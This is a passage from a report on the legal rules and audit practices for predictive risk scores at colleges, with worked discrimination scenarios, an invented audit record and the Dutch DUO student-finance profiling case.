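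Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a college 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action. The office must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and filed a first draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026). Ogletree, an employment law firm, notes that under that draft, a college that couldn't explain how the software had influenced a decision would be in violation. That would be a problem for any college whose vendor treats the model as a trade secret. A revised draft followed on October 6. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wants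 at least a year's delay.

California's rules cover far fewer colleges because they are based on the state's consumer privacy law, which applies to for-profit businesses and not to public or nonprofit universities. Zweifel-Keegan puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year, but a smaller company is also covered if it handles the data of 100,000 consumers or households. A covered college must notify students before using the software and, with some exceptions for admission, offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

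The rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. For a reviewer to count as human involvement, they must know how to interpret the output, analyze it alongside other relevant information, and be able to change the decision. If a large for-profit college's staff are as untrained as those The Markup described, their review might not count, and the rules could apply to the college.

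### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI. In education, these include systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, or assess what level of education someone can get. Admissions scores clearly qualify. A dropout flag that only prompts a phone call may not, but one that steers students between programs comes close to the listed uses. The act exempts some listed systems that play a minor part in decisions, but never those that profile individuals, as dropout scores do.

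The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The university must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell students or applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them. A public university must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A university that builds its own model has both sets of duties. The act also allows suppliers, under strict safeguards, to process data on race to find and correct bias, while American law gives much less assurance that this is permitted.

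These duties were to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until December 2027 at the latest, and EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). A university with a European campus should take its deadline from the amended act. One prohibition has applied since February 2025. Colleges in the EU may not use AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so they can't include boredom inferred from webcam video in a risk score.

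The EU's data protection law, which is also in force, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A vendor's dropout score could also count as one if staff nearly always follow it.

### One flag, several complaints

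A public university has 1,000 Black students and 4,000 White students. Its dropout model doesn't use race, but it flags 300 of the Black students (30 percent) and 400 of the White students (10 percent). Advisors call every flagged student. The nursing program also sees the flags and rejects most flagged applicants. The table shows what a rejected Black student could do, depending on which state the university is in.

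| Where to complain | Is the three-to-one ratio enough? | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| OCR, within 180 days | No | Staff treated Black and White students with the same score differently, or chose the model because of the gap |
| Federal court, under Title VI | No | Proof of intent, which the student's lawyers can seek in the university's files |
| Illinois courts, within two years | It is a strong start | The rejection, and an equally accurate model with a smaller gap |
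| Colorado's attorney general, from January 2027 | It is beside the point | A missing notice or explanation, or a reviewer who deferred to the score |

To persuade OCR, she needs to compare applicants with similar scores. Suppose 60 Black and 60 White applicants to nursing scored between 50 and 60, and the program admitted 12 of the Black applicants (20%) and 24 of the White applicants (40%). Their scores can't explain that difference. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is probably not due to chance. The university could still answer that the White applicants had better science grades.

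In Illinois the university would probably reply that Black students leave more often and that the flags are accurate. A student challenging the flags could respond with a second model that also flagged 700 students and found as many future leavers, but flagged 200 Black and 500 White students. The ratio of Black to White flag rates would then fall from 3 to 1.6 with no loss of accuracy. The disagreements among the six Virginia models suggest that such a model may well exist. She would need other students' data to find it, but FERPA entitles her only to her own record. She would have to get the data through a public records request, as The Markup did, or a court order. Students at a private university would usually need a court order.

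A student whose risk flag led only to a phone call has a weak legal claim everywhere, because it is hard to show that the call harmed her.

If the university fixed the ratio by lowering the threshold for Black students until 10 percent of them had flags, it could face a stronger federal complaint. A White applicant whom nursing rejected at the same score could go to OCR, and the threshold settings would prove that the university had treated him differently by race. The university could instead stop showing flags to the nursing program. Advisors would still call all 700 students, and nobody would lose a place because of a score.

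## Setting up oversight

No federal law requires a university to test a risk score, so testing depends on the university's own rules. The university first has to find out which scores it uses, because staff in one office may not know what another office has bought. The National Association of Student Financial Aid Administrators held listening sessions on AI with its members. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Financial Aid Office* (2026) describes one participant who learned only through informal contact that the admissions office was using AI to screen for fraud. The screening results affected students who then came to the aid office.

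The table lists nine steps and, for each, who should take it and a known failure it would probably have caught. An outside auditor can follow the same list by asking for the document each step should have produced.

| Step | Who should do it | A failure it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| List every score in use | One senior official, with purchasing and IT staff | An aid office learned by chance that admissions was screening applications |
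| Write down the purpose, target and permitted uses | The office that will use the score | Montgomery's target counted graduating as leaving |
| Secure contract rights | Purchasing and legal staff | UMass Amherst had no description of its own model |
| Test accuracy and errors by group | An analyst who did not build or choose the model | UT Austin apparently used GRADE for seven years without comparing groups |
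| Train staff | The head of advising | Advisors with access to Navigate scores rarely knew how to interpret them |
| Tell students and let them contest a score | The registrar | Many Georgia State students didn't know the university scored them |
| Evaluate the effects | An analyst or outside evaluator | Wisconsin kept no systematic record of the help students got |
| Set conditions for switching the score off | The senior official, before launch | St George's was still using its program two years after an employee reported the bias |
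| Publish the results | The senior official | Reporters needed public records requests to count flags |

### Before anyone sees a score

The official who compiles the list should ask each office whether anything ranks, scores or labels students or applicants. Asking whether the office uses AI will miss some models because, as NASFAA points out, predictive models have existed for decades under other names. The official can also check invoices and platform settings, since a vendor may include a score in software the college bought for scheduling appointments.

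The statement of purpose should also say who may see the score. In New America's guidance on ethical use, Ekowo and Palmer (2017) suggest letting advisors see analyses of their own students, while presidents and provosts see only summaries without names. Predictions about prospective students could be limited to enrollment and aid staff. The university can enforce these limits through the platform's access settings and check its logs for anyone who has got around them.

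A college has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The contract should give it a file of every student's score, a list of the model's inputs, and notice before the vendor changes the model. It should also let the college have past classes scored, publish its test results, and keep its scores if another company buys the vendor. *AI Ethical Guidelines*, from a working group of the campus technology association EDUCAUSE, advises colleges to get documentation of a product's algorithms, data sources and biases. If a vendor will grant only one of these terms, the college should choose the student-level scores, because it can test the model with those alone.

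Before testing begins, the analyst should agree with the senior official on which groups to compare and what result would count as a failure. Checking who is on the list should come before any statistics, and at Charlotte it could have exposed the faulty scores in the iPASS trial.

Colleges often lack data on some characteristics, such as whether a student's family recently immigrated. Software that sorts students into clusters can still find groups for which the risk score is wrong unusually often. Someone then has to work out what the students in each group have in common.

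### Once staff are using it

Ekowo and Palmer want staff to learn that the factors behind a score do not necessarily cause the outcome it predicts. They also worry that people who feel guided by numbers will stop questioning their own biases. Trainers could make advisors more cautious by giving them the records of 20 past students the model flagged, asking them to guess who returned, and then showing them the answers.

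Students need to know about a score before they can question it. In April, the legal advocacy group Student Defense (2026) published a Student AI Bill of Rights that calls for telling students when and how AI systems evaluate or track them. Its May guide to reviewing applications recommends disclosing the use of AI before people apply (Student Defense, 2026). Early notice matters more for applicants, who may never gain rights under FERPA.

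It is harder to decide whether students should see the label itself. Under the *Code of practice for learning analytics*, first published in 2015 by Jisc, the UK's digital agency for universities and colleges, students should normally be able to see the labels attached to them. A university may withhold a label that it thinks would harm a student's progress or wellbeing, but only under a policy it has explained, and it must still show the student the underlying data on request. Almost any "high risk" label might discourage someone, so withholding could easily become the norm. A college that adopts this exception should record every refusal and the reason.

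If a student finds a wrong grade among the inputs, the registrar needs to correct it and the analyst needs to score her again. If she thinks a flag kept her out of a nursing program, someone from outside the program needs to reconsider her application without seeing the flag. The college should name a person for each task and set a deadline of a few weeks, because a correction made after classes fill up won't help her.

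For evaluation, Ekowo and Palmer recommend following a well-matched control group for at least one semester. A college needs more than one semester to learn whether students return the next fall.

Before launch, when nobody yet has a project to defend, the senior official should write down the conditions for switching the score off. The college should hide the scores immediately, without waiting for statistical analysis, if staff use them for a barred purpose or the vendor changes the model without notice. It also has to decide what advisors will use instead, such as a list of students with low GPAs, or they will resist losing the score.

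Colleges should publish unfavorable results along with favorable ones. SREB, an education body for states in the American South, recommends that colleges publish reports on which AI tools they use, how they manage the risks and what their evaluations found.

### An audit record

The record below is for an invented flag at a college with 4,000 students. It covers a test on past students and the first year of use, when advisors saw a random half of the flags.

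| Item | Entry, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Score | January persistence score, bought from a vendor |
| Responsible official | Vice provost for student success |
| Auditor | Analyst from a neighboring college |
| Purpose | Choose about 500 students a year for a call from an advisor |
| Target | Enrolled the next September, or graduated |
| Threshold | Flag students who score below 70 |
| Barred uses | Admission to majors, financial aid, discipline |
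| Test data | All 4,000 students enrolled in January 2025, scored later from that month's records |
| Accuracy | c-statistic 0.81; 500 flagged, of whom 260 left; 340 missed |
| Simpler rule | The 500 students with the lowest GPAs included 225 who left |
| What flagged students received in 2026 | 520 flagged; of the 260 whose flags advisors saw, 182 answered a call, 104 met an advisor and 31 got a small grant |
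| Effect | 138 of those 260 returned (53%), compared with 130 of the other 260 (50%); margin of error 9 points |
| Requests | 41 students asked to see their scores; the registrar corrected 6 records |
| Uses outside the purpose | Nursing staff opened 14 flags before the program chose its students; the college removed their access and is reviewing the 14 decisions |
| Decision | Fix |

The auditor's comparison of errors is on the same page.

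| Group in the test data | Students | False flags, as a share of students who stayed | Missed, as a share of students who left | Left, among those who scored 70 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 7% | 57% | 25% |
| Pell recipients | 1,500 | 9% | 53% | 32% |
| Other students | 2,500 | 6% | 60% | 21% |
| Black | 800 | 9% | 50% | 28% |
| White | 2,400 | 6% | 59% | 25% |
| Registered with the disability office | 120 | 12% | 55% | 30% |

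The flag leads only to a phone call, so the last column matters most. Among students who scored 70 to 80, none of whom were flagged, Pell recipients left more often than others by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the score underestimates poorer students' risk of leaving. The 3-point gap between Black and White students is well within its margin of about 8. Only 40 students with registered disabilities scored in that range, and their margin is about 15 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the score is accurate for them.

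"Fix" is the right decision because the flag finds more of the students who leave than the GPA rule does, and because the main fault has a plausible remedy. The college asks the vendor to add each student's unmet cost to the model, and the auditor will repeat the comparison before the scores go live again. Until then, advisors also call Pell recipients who score between 70 and 75. If the last column had shown only small gaps and the calls had clearly raised the return rate, "continue" would have been the right decision. If the review finds that the nursing program rejected any of the 14 students because of a flag, the college should hide all the flags until it has reconsidered those students and found out how the staff got access to the flags.

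One year of results can't show whether the calls work, so the record also needs a rule for when to stop. The college might decide to drop the flag unless, after three years, students with visible flags return at a rate at least 3 percentage points above the others. With 780 students in each half, a useless flag would pass that test about one time in eight, and a flag that raised the return rate by 5 points would pass about four times in five. A stricter rule would let fewer useless flags through but reject more useful ones, and the college has to make that choice before it sees the results.

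### What the existing codes cover

Three codes come closest to a full procedure for colleges.

| | New America (2017) | Jisc | EDUCAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A planning team that includes students | Specific people for the data, the analysis and the interventions | A designated person for each system's output |
| Errors by group | Forbid models with discriminatory results | Avoid bias and treat diverse groups equitably | Regular bias audits |
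| What students can do | Know their rights to their own data | Normally see their labels and correct wrong data | Opt out of data collection |
| Effects of the help | Compare with a control group | Review whether interventions work | Assess systems routinely |
| When to stop | Asks whether a college would drop a biased model | Not covered | Step in when a system fails its goals |

None of the three sets an error rate at which a college should stop using a model, or specifies how many students a test needs. A college could follow any of them in good faith and still use the invented flag for years without noticing its problem with Pell recipients. The three are more useful for deciding who is responsible and what students may see. Jisc's code is the most specific about both, probably because British and European data protection law gives students stronger rights.

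The professional associations' recent guidance covers scores in much less detail. The *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* (2025), from the admission counselors' association NACAC, recommends that members promote ethical practices in the use of AI and that colleges publish the factors they consider in admission and aid decisions. NACAC used to require members to follow its code. In 2017 the Department of Justice identified parts of it as anticompetitive, and since 2020 the guide has contained only recommendations. An association could probably adopt a rule about testing for errors, since it would restrict competition far less than a rule about how colleges recruit. NASFAA's 2026 task force recommended developing training materials, ethical principles and model policies, and deliberately took no position on whether aid offices should use AI.

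A public algorithm register lets outsiders see which systems an institution uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened such registers in 2020, and the Dutch national government has had one since 2022. Entries typically describe a system's purpose, its data and who oversees it. If Georgia State had kept a register, its students could have learned about their scores from it, and reporters would have needed fewer records requests. But a description of the inputs can make a harmful system look harmless, as a Dutch student-finance case shows.

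### The Dutch student-finance case

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. From 2012 until June 2023, the student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whom to check. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the education minister's letter to parliament, software gave students points for age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, and sorted them into six risk categories. DUO staff chose whom to visit from this list. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbors, and DUO could reclaim the grant and add a fine. Some students had to pay based on what their neighbors said, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*.

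The software's three inputs did not include ethnic origin, but it rated students with a non-European migration background "high risk" twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then chose by hand whom to visit, and the first group was six times as likely to be selected, so human review tripled the disparity. The researchers found no sign that officials had done this deliberately. The instructions may have contributed by excluding student residences from visits. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) reports that students in vocational education were also more likely to be flagged.

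The profile didn't predict fraud well either. In 2014 and 2017 DUO had also checked random samples of students, and an evaluation of those years showed that age and type of education predicted fraud too weakly to justify using them. Distance was somewhat predictive, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The minister conceded in the letter that the ministry and DUO had neither evaluated the selection process carefully nor acted on earlier warnings. The fourth and eighth steps in the table would have addressed both failures.

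It took journalists to expose the problem. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* credits the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOSop3 and the newspaper Trouw. The government's response then took years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The minister stopped the profile, and DUO began choosing students at random |
| March 2024 | The minister found that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and apologized |
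| October 2024 | A court overturned one student's penalty because the selection had tainted the evidence |
| November 2024 | The government decided to reverse every fine and repayment since 2012, for about 10,000 students |
| September 2025 | DUO began paying refunds |
| April 2026 | The minister accepted the state's liability for damages |
| 2028 | DUO expects to finish the refunds |
| 2030 | DUO aims to finish paying compensation |

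The data protection authority went further than the minister. According to the trade publication Computable, it found that the criteria had no objective justification and amounted to direct discrimination.

*Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) sets out the compensation terms. The government plans to offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty. It plans to offer the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO penalized €2,000 each plus interest, on top of their refunds. Penalized students can instead ask for an individual assessment of their losses, but they then permanently give up the flat offer and may end up with less. The government budgeted €61 million for the refunds and €80 million for the compensation, and expects about half of the compensation budget to go to administration.

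DUO rightly contacts students itself, so those who never appealed get the same refund as those who did. The government is also right to pay for independent legal help, because a student who accepts the flat offer gives up any further claim. However, DUO handles the claims arising from its own mistakes, despite students' doubts about its objectivity. The minister defended this as faster and cheaper, since the refunds and the compensation mostly go to the same people. Some students who did cheat will also be paid, because the evidence against them was unlawful and DUO can no longer establish where they lived.

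A college that wrongly kept students out of a program because of a flag can offer them redress only if it knows whom it flagged and what followed. DUO, for example, doesn't have a precise list of the up to 4,000 students it visited during trials of its profile from 2009 to 2012, so those students have to come forward themselves. Under Jisc's code, however, institutions should keep data only for defined periods and delete most personal data when a student asks. A college can limit the data it holds and still be able to offer redress by deleting the model's detailed inputs early and keeping a short record of each flag and the decision it influenced for as long as a student could still complain.

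### Small staffs, small groups and empty audits

Small colleges may have nobody trained to do this work. In NASFAA's survey of 1,233 aid professionals, 70 percent called a lack of staff training or expertise a significant challenge, and 45 percent had received no AI training. But most of the audit record consists of counts and percentages that an analyst can produce in a spreadsheet from three files: the scores, the outcomes and the log of calls. Once those files exist, the work probably takes about a week a year. Colleges in the same state system could audit one another, which would also give each an auditor with no stake in the model. A college that can't spare a week can turn off the scores and give advisors a list of students with low GPAs, which anyone can check.

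Error rates for small groups are noisy, especially at small colleges. In the invented record, combining four years of data would cut the margin of error for students with registered disabilities from about 15 points to about 7. A consistent pattern over several years is also useful evidence, even if no single year is conclusive. Chance alone would make a group's students leave more often than their scores predict in five years out of five only about 3 percent of the time.

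Checking many groups creates false alarms, and comparing 11 universities may have done so in the MAAPS trial. A college should therefore confirm a surprising gap on the next year's students before it changes the model, unless the flag is keeping people out of something. Waiting a year could then do more harm than acting on a false alarm. Error rates are useless for a group of ten students, so someone should read their files instead.

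The best-supported objection is that audits turn into paperwork. NASFAA's review found that 77 percent of colleges' formal AI policies required human oversight, but usually as a general principle, without saying what a reviewer should do. Human reviews at St George's and DUO both failed to catch the bias, and DUO's made it worse.

Setting the pass mark in advance and publishing the figures both make it harder to approve a model without proper scrutiny. A college can also test the audit itself. Before the auditor starts, a colleague replaces the test data with a copy in which every first-generation student's score is ten points higher. An auditor who approves that file would have approved a real model with the same fault.
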